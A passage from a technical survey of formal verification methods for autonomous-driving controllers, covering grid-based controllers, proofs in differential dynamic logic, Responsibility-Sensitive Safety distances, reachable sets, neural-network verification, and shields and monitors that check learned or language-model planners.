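The positions and speeds of four vehicles make eight numbers. If each number's range is divided into 100 intervals, the grid has 100⁸ = 10¹⁶ cells. With seven bits per number, a diagram needs 8 × 7 = 56 Boolean variables to identify a cell.

The main problem is the time needed to calculate the motion out of each cell for each action, which the program usually has to do before it can build the diagram for the steps. At a million cells per second, this would take more than 300 years for a single action. The number of variables is less of a problem, since Bryant's diagrams handled arithmetic units with up to 134 inputs.

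Hsu and colleagues worked on a much smaller problem, computing a controller that steers a simple vehicle between stationary obstacles to a goal. The state has three numbers, two for the position and one for the heading. With a single fine grid, the calculation took 3,408 seconds, of which 2,590 were spent on the steps between cells.

Their "lazy" method took 609 seconds. It starts with large cells and calculates the motion from smaller cells only where the large ones do not lead to a solution, mostly near obstacles. The saving depends on having open space. With 20 obstacles, the method had to explore the whole area with the smallest cells and was slightly slower than a version that calculated all the steps in advance.

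Using smaller cells takes much more computation as the number of dimensions grows. Halving the cell width multiplies the number of cells by 8 in three dimensions and by 256 in eight.

### Making the stored controller smaller

A controller usually allows several actions in the same cell. In *Optimal Symbolic Controllers Determinization for BDD storage*, Zapreev, Verdier and Mazo (2018) test how much space a program can save by keeping only one action per cell. They prove that finding the choice of actions that gives the smallest diagram is NP-complete, so they compare faster methods that do not guarantee the smallest one.

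The "local" method repeatedly halves the state space. As soon as all the cells in a region have an allowed action in common, it assigns that action to the whole region. If several actions qualify, it picks one arbitrarily. The "combined" method picks the one that ranks highest in a single list, made for the whole state space, that puts widely usable actions first.

One of the test problems was path planning for an autonomous vehicle. The table shows the file sizes of its controllers and the time the local method needed:

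| Available actions | All allowed actions kept | One action, local method | One action, combined method | Time, local method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 49 | 22.0 kB | 10.5 kB | 9.8 kB | 1.4 s |
| 169 | 28.5 kB | 12.0 kB | 11.0 kB | 1.8 s |
| 441 | 54.7 kB | 19.4 kB | 17.4 kB | 2.9 s |
| 729 | 52.4 kB | 18.4 kB | 15.8 kB | 3.4 s |
| 1,087 | 60.8 kB | 18.9 kB | 16.3 kB | 4.0 s |

The combined method made the vehicle's controllers 55% to 73% smaller. Across all 67 controllers in the study, its results were on average 14% smaller than the local method's. The times cover only choosing the actions, not computing the original controller, which is usually harder.

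The reduction in size matters more for larger controllers. One for landing an aircraft shrank from 9.6 MB to 0.19 MB. For a car, however, the discarded actions may include the comfortable ones. Discarding actions in this way produced the three-node cruise controller that always slowed to its minimum speed. If another part of the planner chooses among the safe actions, engineers have to store all of them.

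### Lane grids for manoeuvres

A planner that uses only each car's lane and the order of the cars can work with a much coarser grid. *Hybrid Spatiotemporal Logic for Automotive Applications* divides a motorway into cells one lane wide and adds the operators Front, Back, Left and Right to temporal logic, each of which moves the point of view by one cell. A formula can also name a vehicle's position and refer to it later. For example, @ego moves the point of view to the ego vehicle, so G @ego ¬other means "the other car is never in the ego vehicle's cell".

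The simplest of its three algorithms generates every possible sequence of positions and tests the formula on each. On a grid of 5 × 3 cells with two cars, there are about 580 billion sequences of up to five time steps. The fastest algorithm uses assumptions about motion to rule out sequences. If each car can only stay where it is or move forward one cell, at most about 77,000 remain.

The researchers tested the algorithms on car following, avoiding a hazard, crossing a junction, overtaking and joining a platoon (a row of vehicles driving close together). With a limit of ten minutes per run, the simplest algorithm failed on the larger versions of most scenarios, while the fastest solved many of them. The fastest algorithm had no advantage in the hazard scenario, which the researchers had designed to offer no shortcuts.

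The software is meant for offline tasks such as generating test cases. If a search finds no violation, the property holds for every sequence up to the chosen length, as in bounded model checking. The result is weaker evidence about a real car than a controller from Pessoa or SCOTS, because the modeller decides which moves between cells are possible, whereas those tools derive the moves from the equations of motion.

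### Proofs for all speeds at once

For the vehicle approaching an obstacle, a single inequality can replace the whole grid. The vehicle can stop in time if

d ≥ v² / (2b)

where d is the gap, v the speed and b the braking deceleration. If this holds now and the vehicle brakes fully, it continues to hold until the vehicle stops. The inequality is therefore an invariant, and it covers every speed, gap and braking strength.

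Differential dynamic logic (dL) is a language for proving such statements about hybrid systems. The theorem prover KeYmaera X uses it. A car model in dL is a small program that combines ordinary assignments with differential equations such as x′ = v and v′ = a, where the prime now means a rate of change. The formula [α] φ means that φ is true after every run of the program α. A typical safety claim has the form

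init → [(env; ctrl; plant)*] safe

In each cycle, *env* assigns any permitted values to the inputs, *ctrl* makes a decision, and *plant* moves the car for up to T seconds. The star means the cycle repeats any number of times. To prove the claim, a person looks for an invariant that implies safety, and KeYmaera X helps prove that the invariant holds at the start and after every cycle.

### Five versions of a safety controller

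*Formal Development of Safe Automated Driving using Differential Dynamic Logic* (Selvaraj, Ahrendt and Fabian, 2022) applies this method to driving within a lane. The ordinary driving software requests an acceleration in every cycle. A small safety controller passes the request on if it is safe and otherwise brakes as hard as possible. The ordinary software can be arbitrarily complex, because the proof only assumes that its requests stay within fixed limits.

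The car must not be faster than a critical speed when it reaches a critical position, such as the stop line at a red light, where the critical speed is zero. The five versions of the controller differ in how they judge a request:

| Version | Critical speed | How the safety controller judges a request |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | zero | assumes that the car accelerates as hard as permitted until the next check |
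| 2 | zero or more | same as version 1 |
| 3 | zero | assumes that the car does what the software has requested |
| 4 | zero or more | same as version 3 |
| 5 | zero | calculates the braking that would be needed and compares it with a threshold |

Versions 1 and 3 allow the request only if the distance to the critical position is at least

vT + aT²/2 + (v + aT)² / (2b)

The first two terms are the distance covered before the next check, and the last is the distance needed to stop afterwards. In version 1, a is the highest acceleration the software may request, while in version 3 it is the acceleration the software has actually requested.

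For example, take a car travelling at 10 m/s with a cycle of 0.5 seconds, a maximum permitted acceleration of 2 m/s² and emergency braking of 5 m/s². Version 1 requires 17.35 metres. If the software commands braking at 2 m/s², version 3 requires 12.85 metres, so it does not interrupt a gentle, driver-like stop as early.

Version 3 needs an extra condition, which the proof exposed. Suppose the car is moving at 1 m/s, a cycle lasts one second, and the software asks to brake at 2 m/s². The formula gives

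1 − 1 + (−1)² / 10 = 0.1 metres

But the car needs 0.25 metres to stop when braking at 2 m/s². If the line is 0.2 metres away, the controller allows the request and the car stops 5 centimetres past the line. The error arises because the car stops after half a second, but the formula covers the full second, as if the car then reversed. Selvaraj and colleagues therefore use the ordinary stopping-distance formula, with the requested braking, whenever the car would stop before the next check.

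They also show how a small modelling choice could have hidden this fault. If the model only considers cycles that last exactly T seconds, KeYmaera X can prove the faulty version safe. In the example, the car stops halfway through the one-second cycle. Because the model does not allow negative speeds, the motion cannot continue for the full second, and the model discards the run in which the car crosses the line. The correct model lets each cycle end at any time up to T, so it covers every moment of the motion.

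KeYmaera X can also compare designs. Selvaraj and colleagues proved that version 3 never needs a larger distance than versions 1 and 5, for any speed, request or parameters that satisfy their assumptions. A simulation could have compared the designs only in the cases someone chose to run.

The proofs assume that the car carries out each request exactly and without delay, that it never rolls backwards, and that the critical position is never closer than the emergency stopping distance. Because of the last assumption, safety also depends on the software that calculates the critical position. When the car is following another, that software can add the leading car's stopping distance, v² / (2B), to the leading car's current position. The paper describes B as the leading car's minimum braking, but the calculation is safe only if B is its maximum braking, because a car that brakes harder stops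 sooner.

Selvaraj and colleagues found all the invariants by hand. They expect delays and disturbances to make this harder, and a lane change would add variables.

### The minimum distance in Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

*On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* presents a set of driving rules called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). A car that follows the rules may still be in a crash, but it should never be to blame for one. Mobileye, a supplier of driver-assistance technology, bases its self-driving car on RSS.

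The best-known rule sets the minimum distance to a car ahead in the same lane:

d_min = vρ + aρ²/2 + (v + aρ)² / (2b) − w² / (2B)

If the result is negative, the minimum distance is zero. The symbols are:

- v: speed of the car behind
- w: speed of the car ahead
- ρ: response time, during which the car behind has not yet reacted
- a: highest acceleration of the car behind during the response time
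- b: braking that the car behind is certain to apply after the response time
- B: hardest braking of the car ahead

Suppose both cars are travelling at 30 m/s (108 km/h), the response time is 0.5 seconds, a is 2 m/s², b is 4 m/s² and B is 8 m/s². Then

d_min = 15 + 0.25 + 120.125 − 56.25 = 79.125 metres

or about 79.1 metres. The car behind covers the first 15.25 metres before it reacts and another 120.125 metres while it brakes. The car ahead stops after 56.25 metres.

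Most of this distance comes from assuming that the car ahead brakes twice as hard as the car behind. If both brake at 4 m/s², the minimum distance is 22.9 metres. Someone has to choose these braking values, and the choice can change the gap from less than one second to more than two and a half. If b is higher than the car can manage on a wet road, the distance is too short.

RSS has a similar rule for the sideways distance. A situation counts as dangerous only if both the lengthwise and sideways distances are too short, so two cars side by side in different lanes are not automatically in danger.

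### Which parts of RSS have machine-checked proofs

The original proofs of RSS were written by hand, and some were only sketches. In *Self-Driving Vehicle Verification Towards a Benchmark*, Roohi, Kaur and colleagues (2018) turned the basic rules into five precise problems for automatic verification software. None of the nine programs they examined could express the problems. Writing out the rules precisely also uncovered weaknesses. The original formula assumes that each car knows the other's exact speed at every moment, so they added a delay. They also set a positive lower limit on the distance, which could otherwise shrink to almost nothing.

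Strauss and Mitsch (2023), in *Slow Down, Move Over*, then proved the lengthwise rules in KeYmaera X, with a person guiding the proof. Their invariant for two cars travelling in the same direction is that the car behind would always stop before the point where the car ahead would stop:

x + v² / (2b) ≤ y + w² / (2B)

Here x and y are the positions of the rear and front cars. The proof shows that the cars do not collide if the rear car drives freely while the distance is sufficient and otherwise brakes at b or harder.

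They also covered two cars driving towards each other in the same lane. Both must brake, so the minimum distance is the sum of their stopping distances, including the distance each car travels during its response time. With the same values as before, it is 270.75 metres.

A second set of proofs shows that both distances are the smallest possible. If the cars start any closer, some permitted behaviour leads to a collision. A shorter safe distance therefore requires stronger assumptions, such as weaker braking by the car ahead.

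Strauss and Mitsch did not prove the sideways rules, so the machine-checked part of RSS covers car following and head-on encounters but not the sideways movement in a lane change. The lengthwise invariants do not carry over directly, because a car has to stop before it can change from driving forwards to reversing, but it can drift left and then right without stopping sideways in between.

They also wrote controllers that make one choice wherever the rules allow several, and proved that such a controller stays within the rules. The proof still holds when the controller is translated to Python, provided the computer's rounded numbers behave like exact ones. Engineers can also monitor whether the conditions of such a proof hold on the road.

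### Every position the others could reach

The third approach considers only the next few seconds of the current scene. The ego vehicle's plan is safe for that period if it never overlaps with the other vehicles' reachable sets, the positions they could occupy at each moment.

Suppose a car ahead is moving at 20 m/s and can accelerate at up to 2 m/s² or brake at up to 8 m/s². Measured from its current position, its reachable set grows like this:

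| Time | Nearest position | Farthest position | Length of the set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 16 m | 21 m | 5 m |
| 2 s | 24 m | 44 m | 20 m |
| 3 s | 25 m | 69 m | 44 m |

After 2.5 seconds, the car may have stopped at 25 metres, so the nearest position no longer changes. The program also has to add the length and width of both vehicles.

Reachable sets cover every motion within the stated limits, so the check does not depend on guessing what the other driver intends. The sets grow quickly, so the method works only over short periods. A plan that is safe for three seconds could still end in an inevitable collision state, so it also needs a safe ending, such as a stop in a place the others cannot reach.

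The program can calculate the reachable sets for each vehicle separately, so adding a vehicle adds one more calculation, whereas in a grid it multiplies the number of cells. The method is cautious because it allows for every driver doing the worst thing at the same time.

### Reachable sets in the decision layer

Ahn, Berntorp and colleagues (2020), in *Reachability-based Decision Making for Autonomous Driving*, use reachable sets to decide when a manoeuvre may begin. The route supplies a sequence of driving modes, such as following a lane, moving to the next lane and stopping at a junction. Each mode has a target region. The decision layer works as follows:

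1. It calculates the backward reachable set of each target region, which contains all states from which the vehicle can still get there.
2. It keeps the vehicle inside the backward sets of all the later targets, so that a decision now does not make a later one impossible.
3. It starts the next mode only if the vehicle can also avoid all inevitable collision states.
4. If traffic makes the next mode impossible, it switches to a backup route. For example, the vehicle stays in its lane and stops at the end of it.

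The decision layer only determines whether a suitable trajectory exists. A separate motion planner then computes one, without spending time on unreachable goals.

The decision layer's model of the car has only position, speed and heading, which makes long predictions fast. Ahn and colleagues treat the difference between this model and the more accurate one used elsewhere in the system as a disturbance of limited size. They shrink the backward sets and enlarge the areas to avoid by a corresponding amount. Their proof covers both safety and progress towards the destination, as long as the real difference stays within the limit.

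They tested the system in simulations and on small car-like robots. The tests show that the modules work together on physical vehicles, but not that the limits on the disturbance hold for a full-size car at motorway speed. Selvaraj and colleagues consider heavy computation the main weakness of reachable sets, since the car has to calculate them while driving. They note that researchers have reduced the load by using simpler, more cautious models and by combining the sets with optimisation.

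Gu and colleagues avoid much of this work by adding a safety zone around the planned path. If a mathematical condition limits how far the vehicle can stray from its path, the program only has to check that obstacles stay out of the zone. It can then use discrete time steps and cells whose size follows from that limit. Obstacles can appear and move in any way the model allows. Gu and colleagues found faults in an existing collision-avoidance algorithm and verified an improved version with the model checker UPPAAL STRATEGO.

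### Choosing a method

All three approaches look for states from which the vehicle can remain safe. They differ in who or what finds these states, and when:

| | Grid | Proof in dL | Reachable sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it proves | The computed controller is safe from every cell in its set, at the sampling instants | A rule is safe for all speeds, distances and parameters that satisfy the assumptions, at every moment | One plan is safe in the current scene, for a few seconds or until a safe stop |
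| Manual effort | Modest: model, cell sizes and specification | High: a person has to find the invariants | Moderate: model and limits on other vehicles' behaviour |
| Number of vehicles | Very few, since each one multiplies the number of cells | One or two in the proofs described here | Many, since the program can treat them separately |
| Speed | Minutes to an hour for three dimensions, but done in advance | Slow to develop, but the finished rule is a short formula | Has to run again for each new plan while driving |

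For a lane change among six other cars, a grid would be far too large to compute, as would a table with an entry for every state. The proofs of RSS would cover the distances to the cars ahead and behind, but not the sideways movement. Reachable sets can cover the whole manoeuvre and can also safeguard a learned planner. But in dense traffic, the reachable sets of the six cars may leave no free space, and the vehicle then has to stay in its lane even if a human driver could have merged safely.

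## Learned planners and checks made while driving

Reachable sets can safeguard an unverified planner, which matters because many planners now learn from data. Some are end-to-end networks, like the one in Tesla's Full Self-Driving, which turn camera images directly into driving commands. Others are large language models, which receive a description of the scene and return a decision. *SANDRA* (Lin, Illing and Althoff, 2025) lists 21 systems built around language models. Thirteen return a manoeuvre such as "change to the left lane". The rest return points for the car to drive through, steering commands, program code or descriptions of the traffic. Ten of the 21 include a safety check, such as fixed rules or a second language model, but none of these checks is a proof.

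Engineers cannot list the decisions of such a planner in a table, as the designers of ACAS Xu did for 449 million states. A black-and-white image of 28 × 28 pixels, far coarser than any car's camera image, has 2⁷⁸⁴ possible versions, or about 10²³⁶. A network also contains no explicit rule like s ∧ g ∧ r that a program could turn into a diagram. Engineers can try to verify the network as a whole, or leave it unverified and check each action before the car carries it out.

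### One neuron as a decision diagram

Each neuron in a neural network multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds up the results and passes on a value that depends on the sum. In a binarized neural network, the weights and the values passed between neurons are all +1 or −1. Each product is then +1 if the input equals the weight and −1 if it does not, so the sum depends only on how many inputs equal their weights.

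Suppose a neuron has three yes/no inputs, with +1 for yes and −1 for no:

- a: the car ahead is slow
- b: the gap in the left lane is sufficient
- c: the vehicle's exit is close

The weights are +1, +1 and −1, and the neuron answers yes if the sum is at least 0. The sum is 3 if all three inputs agree with their weights, 1 if two agree, −1 if one agrees and −3 if none does. The neuron therefore answers yes exactly when at least two of a, b and ¬c are true. A diagram for this rule only has to keep track of the number of agreeing inputs so far:

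| Node | Tests | Agreeing so far | If false, go to | If true, go to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | a | 0 | B₀ | B₁ |
| B₀ | b | 0 | 0 | C |
| B₁ | b | 1 | C | 1 |
| C | c | 1 | 1 | 0 |

*BDD4BNN* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) gives an algorithm that builds such a diagram for any number of inputs n and any threshold k. The diagram needs k(n − k + 1) decision nodes, which is 4 in the example and 2,550 for a neuron with 100 inputs and a threshold of 50.

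Ordinary weights can produce the same diagram. Shi, Shih and colleagues (2020), in *On Tractable Representations of Binary Neural Networks*, a study from the University of California, Los Angeles, use a neuron that answers yes if

1.15a + 0.95b − 1.05c ≥ 0.52

where each input is now 1 or 0. This is the same function as before. With many inputs, however, ordinary weights can produce a different sum for almost every combination, and the diagram may need about 2^(n/2) nodes. Rounding the weights reduces the number of different sums. For a neuron with 256 inputs that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, Shi and colleagues found that weights with two digits still gave 98.6% accuracy. With five digits, the program ran out of memory in all ten attempts.

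### Joining the neurons

Call the first neuron p, and add a second neuron q with weights +1, −1 and +1, which answers yes if at least two of a, ¬b and c are true. The network changes lane if both neurons answer yes. To find out when that happens, a program combines the diagrams and eliminates p and q, much as a model checker eliminates the old state when it calculates successors:

∃p ∃q: (p ↔ at least two of a, b, ¬c) ∧ (q ↔ at least two of a, ¬b, c) ∧ p ∧ q = a ∧ (b ↔ c)

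This network changes lane in two of the eight possible cases. In both, the car ahead is slow. In the first, the gap is sufficient and the exit is close. In the second, neither is true, so the vehicle moves into a gap that is too short. This fault is obvious from the diagram but not from the six weights.

BDD4BNN works in the same way, one layer of neurons at a time. For each layer, it considers only the combinations of values that the previous layer can produce. It ends with one diagram for each possible answer of the network. The diagram for a single neuron is small, but the diagram for a whole layer must track all its neurons' counts at once, so it can grow exponentially with the number of neurons.

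### How large the networks were

Zhang and colleagues tested their program on networks that recognise handwritten digits. When the diagrams had to cover every possible input, the largest network the program could handle had 36 input pixels and 25 hidden neurons (neurons between the input and output layers). This took three hours and 153 million diagram nodes. For a network with 64 pixels, the program did not finish within its eight-hour limit. The 36-pixel network recognised only 27% of the digits, so the method covered all inputs only for networks too inaccurate to be useful.

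They then restricted the inputs to images that differ from a given image in at most r pixels. One network with 784 pixels and 180 hidden neurons recognised 88% of the digits. For r = 6, there are about 320 trillion such images for each starting image. The program took four minutes on average, while running the network on all of them at a million images per second would have taken ten years.

The diagrams were less useful for a network with 100 pixels and a single hidden layer of 100 neurons. For r = 4, the program took 11 minutes, while running the network on all 4.1 million images, at 10,000 images per second, would have taken seven. For r = 6, the program ran out of memory on all ten starting images. The 784-pixel network had no hidden layer with more than 50 neurons, so the number of neurons per layer probably mattered more than the number of pixels.

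### Questions that need a count

With a decision diagram, a program can count exactly how many images a network misreads and sort them by the wrong answer, whereas a yes-or-no verifier returns "no" whether the network misreads one image in a billion or one in three. When Zhang and colleagues changed up to two pixels in an image of a 1, the 784-pixel network sometimes read it as a 2 but never as any other wrong digit. In traffic, the type of error matters as much as its frequency. Zhang and colleagues suggest that misreading a dog as a cat may be acceptable, but misreading a tree as a car is not.

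Shi and colleagues calculate the fewest inputs that must flip to change a network's answer. They start with all input combinations for which the network's answer is yes, keep only those for which it stays yes whichever single input flips, and repeat the step with the remaining set. A combination that survives two rounds, for example, needs at least three flips. In the lane-change network above, no combination survives the first round.

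They applied this to two small networks that distinguish ones from twos in 256-pixel images. The networks differed only in the random numbers used to start training. Their accuracy was similar, at 98.2% and 96.9%, but on average over all 2²⁵⁶ possible images, it took 11.8 pixel changes to alter the first network's answer and 3.6 to alter the second's. Most of these images look like random noise, so the averages over real test images, 4.5 and 2.6, are more relevant.

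The same analysis showed that another network classified any image as a "zero" if three particular pixels were white, regardless of the other 253. Shi and colleagues set the other pixels to draw a convincing "one", and the network still classified it as a "zero".

These diagrams were sentential decision diagrams, which are more general than BDDs because their nodes test conditions on groups of variables. They had between 203 and 5,900 nodes. They were probably this small because the networks use small filters to reduce the 256 pixels to nine yes/no values, which are the last neuron's only inputs.

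### Solvers for binarized networks

A SAT solver can check a binarized network by searching for one image that the network misclassifies. In *Efficient Exact Verification of Binarized Neural Networks*, Jia and Rinard (2020) extended a solver to work directly with conditions of the form "at least k of these inputs agree". They also trained their networks to have few connections and low thresholds, which makes the solver's task easier.

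In one test on handwritten digits, every pixel could change by up to a tenth of the brightness range. The solver took 0.016 seconds per image on average for the binarized network, while a different solver took 5.5 seconds for an ordinary network of the same design. The binarized network was proved to read 89% of the test images correctly under any such change, compared with 94% for the ordinary network. The loss of accuracy was larger for small colour photographs. Without any changes to the images, the best binarized network recognised 47% of them, compared with 61% for ordinary networks.

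Binarized networks also avoid a problem that rounding causes in verifying ordinary networks. Most verifiers for ordinary networks treat the numbers in a network as exact, but a computer rounds them. Jia and Rinard point out that an attacker can use the difference to construct images that a network misreads even though it has been verified as safe.

In *A Mixed Integer Programming Approach for Verifying Properties of Binarized Neural Networks*, Lazarus and Kochenderfer (2022) translated networks into equations and inequalities for an optimisation program. They tested part of one ACAS Xu property with some inputs fixed. The check took 41 seconds for an ordinary network and 2.4 and 5.7 seconds for two binarized ones. The first binarized network violated the property, and both fitted the training data less well than the ordinary network. A network that is easy to verify may therefore be a worse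 planner.

### Verifiers for ordinary networks

Current verifiers for ordinary networks calculate limits for every neuron and refine them where they are too loose. Take a network with one input x between 0 and 1 and two neurons:

u = max(0, x − 0.5) and v = max(0, 0.5 − x)

Suppose we want to prove that the sum of two neurons' values, u + v, is always below 0.8. Each value lies between 0 and 0.5, so adding their maximums only shows that the sum is at most 1. The verifier then splits the inputs at x = 0.5. In the lower half u is 0 and in the upper half v is 0, so the sum is at most 0.5 in both, which proves the property. Leading verifiers use tighter limits and examine many such cases at once on graphics processors.

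*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports eight teams and 25 groups of test problems. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) lists 13 programs and 30 groups, with 3,618 questions about 553 networks. Programs earned 10 points for each correct answer and lost 150 for each wrong one. α,β-CROWN won, and Vibecheck, which its developers created in two months with an AI coding tool, came second.

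The largest network in the 2026 competition, an image classifier, has 138 million parameters and about 150,000 inputs. The programs had an average of 20 minutes for each of 18 questions about it and could leave a question unanswered without losing points. Some answers are weaker than a proof. The program NNV, for example, can use a statistical method for large networks that gives only probabilistic guarantees.

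Several of the competition's problems come from driving. One group involves binarized networks that recognise traffic signs. These have 0.9 to 1.7 million parameters, compared with about 47,000 in the largest network that Zhang and colleagues tested with diagrams. A new group involves a network for adaptive cruise control. Since 2026, the competition's language for writing questions has also allowed non-linear conditions, which are needed for questions about stopping distance because its formula includes the square of the speed.

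A planner whose inputs are distances and speeds is the easiest to verify, because engineers can write a condition such as "the gap is too short" as a formula. For a planner that uses camera images, they would need a formula for "all images with a motorcycle in the next lane", and nobody knows how to write one. A common substitute is to check whether the network's output stays the same when the pixels of one image change slightly. This check covers small changes to a known scene, but not new scenes.

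Another group in the competition partly solves this by joining a network that generates camera images of a vehicle at a chosen distance to a second network that evaluates them. The verifier then has to cover only five input numbers, including the distance, instead of every pixel. The proof holds only for images the generator can produce.

Language models are even larger. Lin and colleagues tested two, and their paper gives the size of one as both 0.8 billion and 8 billion parameters. Either figure is more than five times the size of the largest network in the competition.

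### Shields

A shield stores the safe actions for every state of a model and overrides the planner whenever it proposes any other. Engineers compute it in advance, in the same way as a safe controller on a grid. In the braking model, the shield has to keep the vehicle within the safe set of 20 states, which excludes (1,2). Suppose a learned planner can choose to brake, keep its speed or accelerate, which changes the closing speed by at most 1. The shield then allows

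- a new closing speed of 0 in every state,
- a new closing speed of 1 if the gap is at least 2,
- a new closing speed of 2 if the gap is at least 4.

This excludes 9 of the 60 combinations of state and action. In (3,2), for example, the shield allows the vehicle only to brake. The planner cannot cause a collision in this model, however badly it has been trained.

How often the shield intervenes depends on the planner. If a planner always accelerates, the vehicle would go from (7,0) through (6,1) and (4,2) to (2,2) without intervention. The shield would then override the planner in every later step, stopping the vehicle in (1,0). A sensible planner might never trigger the shield. The shield is also less restrictive than the fixed rule with a threshold of 3, which always brakes at a gap of 3 or less and can leave the vehicle stuck there. With the shield, a vehicle standing in (3,0) can creep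 forward to (1,0).

A BDD can store the shield as a yes/no function of the state and the action, so checking an action takes at most one test per bit, which is seven in this model. The controllers that Pessoa and SCOTS store as BDDs could also serve as shields if engineers keep all the allowed actions. In 2018, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues proposed shields for reinforcement learning, in which a planner learns by trial and error. Shields are quick to use, but like every controller computed on a grid, they are practical only for very few vehicles.

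### Monitors derived from a proof

A monitor can be a short formula instead of a stored set. Strauss and Mitsch used ModelPlex, a method that derives such a formula from a model in KeYmaera X. From the model of the RSS distance rule, they obtained a condition that compares the situation before a decision with the decision itself. For the car behind, it amounts to

(gap ≥ d_min ∧ −B ≤ a_new ≤ a) ∨ (gap ≤ d_min ∧ (a_new ≤ −b ∨ (v = 0 ∧ a_new = 0)))

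where a_new is the acceleration that the controller has chosen, and the other symbols have the same meaning as in the RSS formula. If the gap is sufficient, any acceleration within the limits is allowed. If it is too short, the car has to brake at b or harder, or remain stationary. With both cars at 30 m/s and the earlier values, d_min is 79.1 metres. The monitor would accept gentle acceleration at a gap of 85 metres and raise an alarm at 75.

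The formula contains similar conditions for the car ahead. If that car brakes harder than B, the monitor detects the mismatch with the model. But detecting it cannot restore the guarantee, because the minimum distance was calculated for weaker braking.

Strauss and Mitsch tested the monitor in a simulation where the rear car's controller was deliberately made to accelerate for one step too long. The monitor raised an alarm at that step, when braking as RSS requires would still have prevented the collision. If a simulated crash happens without an earlier alarm, the fault is in the model. The test covered only one scenario, so it doesn't show how often a monitor would interrupt a learned planner in normal traffic. The computing time should be negligible, since the car only has to evaluate one formula. Like the proof, the monitor covers only the distance along the lane.

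### A reachable-set check around a language model

SanDRA, the system that Lin, Illing and Althoff developed, checks the suggestions of a language model with reachable sets. In each cycle, it

1. describes the road, the ego vehicle and the surrounding traffic in words,
2. asks the language model for three actions, ranked from best to worst, each combining a speed choice (keep, accelerate, decelerate or stop) with a lane choice (stay, left or right),
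3. translates each action into temporal logic, so that "accelerate and stay in lane" becomes G(a > 0.2) ∧ G(in current lane), with the acceleration a in m/s²,
4. calculates which positions the ego vehicle could reach while following this formula and avoiding the other vehicles, and
5. accepts the first action for which this set does not become empty before the end of the prediction.

If no action passes, the car carries out a fail-safe plan, usually braking to a stop. In one example, the car was approaching a junction, and the user had asked it to drive faster. The language model's first suggestion was to accelerate and move to the right. The reachable set for this action became empty after 2.4 seconds because of a car ahead, so SanDRA rejected it. It also rejected the second suggestion and accepted the third, which was to slow down and stay in lane.

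SanDRA's rejections are more reliable than its approvals. The program uses a simple model that includes every motion the car can make and some that it cannot, so the set it calculates is slightly too large. If the set is empty, no safe motion exists. Otherwise, a motion planner still has to find a safe motion that the real car can make. Such a motion may not exist, and if the planner finds none, the car needs the fail-safe plan.

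Lin and colleagues first tested the suggestions on 800 recorded city scenes, using the recorded paths of the other vehicles as predictions. The rejection rate for the first suggestion was 8% to 15%, depending on whether the human driver had kept a steady speed, accelerated or slowed down. It was 16% where the driver had moved left and 26% where the driver had moved right, but the data included only about 13 lane changes. At least one of the three suggestions passed in 98% to 99% of the scenes where the driver had stayed in lane.

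They then let the system drive in a motorway simulation. For comparison, they used DiLu, an earlier system in which a language model draws on stored driving experience. Some versions of SanDRA assumed that each other vehicle would keep its speed, and others allowed for everything it could do within set limits. Some also had to obey three traffic rules, on safe distance, unnecessary braking and speed limits. The table shows the results for dense traffic on four lanes, where DiLu crashed most often. Each row covers 30 runs of six seconds, or 30 decision steps:

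| System | Runs without a collision | Steps without a collision or rule violation | Steps with fail-safe braking | Distance in completed runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiLu | 53% | 8.0 of 30 | – | 94.8 m |
| SanDRA, constant speeds | 73% | 10.9 of 30 | 6.8% | 93.7 m |
| SanDRA, constant speeds and traffic rules | 97% | 19.9 of 30 | 25.0% | 68.4 m |
| SanDRA, all motions within limits | 100% | 14.1 of 30 | 7.4% | 88.6 m |
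| SanDRA, all motions within limits and traffic rules | 100% | 20.9 of 30 | 26.9% | 70.1 m |

Allowing for all motions within the limits prevented every collision in all three traffic settings, and in dense traffic the car covered only 7% less distance than with DiLu. Adding the traffic rules reduced the distance by about a quarter, partly because most simulation runs started with the ego vehicle too close to the car ahead, so it had to brake first. Without the traffic rules, the car often avoided a collision by braking abruptly, which would be dangerous with an inattentive driver behind. It obeyed the rule against unnecessary braking in only 14 to 16 of the 30 steps.

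The 90 runs without a collision add up to only nine minutes of driving for each version. The experiment also did not test SanDRA's own language model without the check, so it does not show how much of the improvement over DiLu comes from the check. In light traffic, the version that assumed constant speeds crashed more often than DiLu.

The check took 0.033 seconds on average. The larger language model, which ran in a data centre, took 5.56 seconds, and the smaller one, on a desktop computer, took 0.67. In the simulation, the car made a new decision every 0.2 seconds, and a real car at 30 m/s covers 167 metres in 5.56 seconds. Checking all 12 combinations of speed and lane choices took longer than checking three, but less time than the language model needed to answer. A system without a language model could therefore check all 12 and choose among the safe ones with a fixed preference. The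 language model would be worth the delay only if it made better choices than this simpler system.

### What the guard depends on

Shields, monitors and reachable-set checks all start from a description of the scene. If the perception system misses a motorcycle, the check has no forbidden area there and may approve a lane change into the motorcycle. The problem is worse if the planner and the check use the same perception system, because both then make the same mistake. A separate, simpler sensor for the check would reduce this risk.

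The guard also needs an alternative to the action it rejects. In the method that Lin and colleagues rely on, the car always keeps a fail-safe plan ready and starts a new action only if it has found another fail-safe plan to follow it. By induction, a car that starts with such a plan always has one. Each plan must end in a state that stays safe. On a motorway, this could be following the car ahead with a cruise control that engineers have proved correct, since stopping in a live lane is hardly safe. The induction fails if the car starts without a fail-safe plan or if other vehicles do something the predictions did not include. One of the 30 runs with constant speeds and traffic rules still ended in a collision, although the car braked in a quarter of all steps. Fail-safe braking can come too late if the car is already in an inevitable collision state.

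The assumptions about other road users therefore determine both safety and progress. Lin and colleagues allow other vehicles to accelerate at up to 12 m/s², more than almost any car can manage, but their guarantee covers only behaviour consistent with the assumed traffic rules, so it may not cover a driver who cuts in illegally. They looked only 1.6 seconds ahead with the cautious predictions, compared with 3 seconds with the constant-speed ones, because the sets of possible positions grow so quickly. Beyond that, the car depends entirely on its fail-safe plan.

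## What a proof about the model shows about the vehicle

A proof that a model satisfies a property establishes the car's safety only if perception describes the scene correctly, the model's time steps are fine enough, and the code behaves like the model. The proof's assumptions must also hold on the road, the property must express what people want, and the verification tool must have no error that hides a violation. Any of these conditions can fail without the tool reporting a problem.

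### Perception, timing and code

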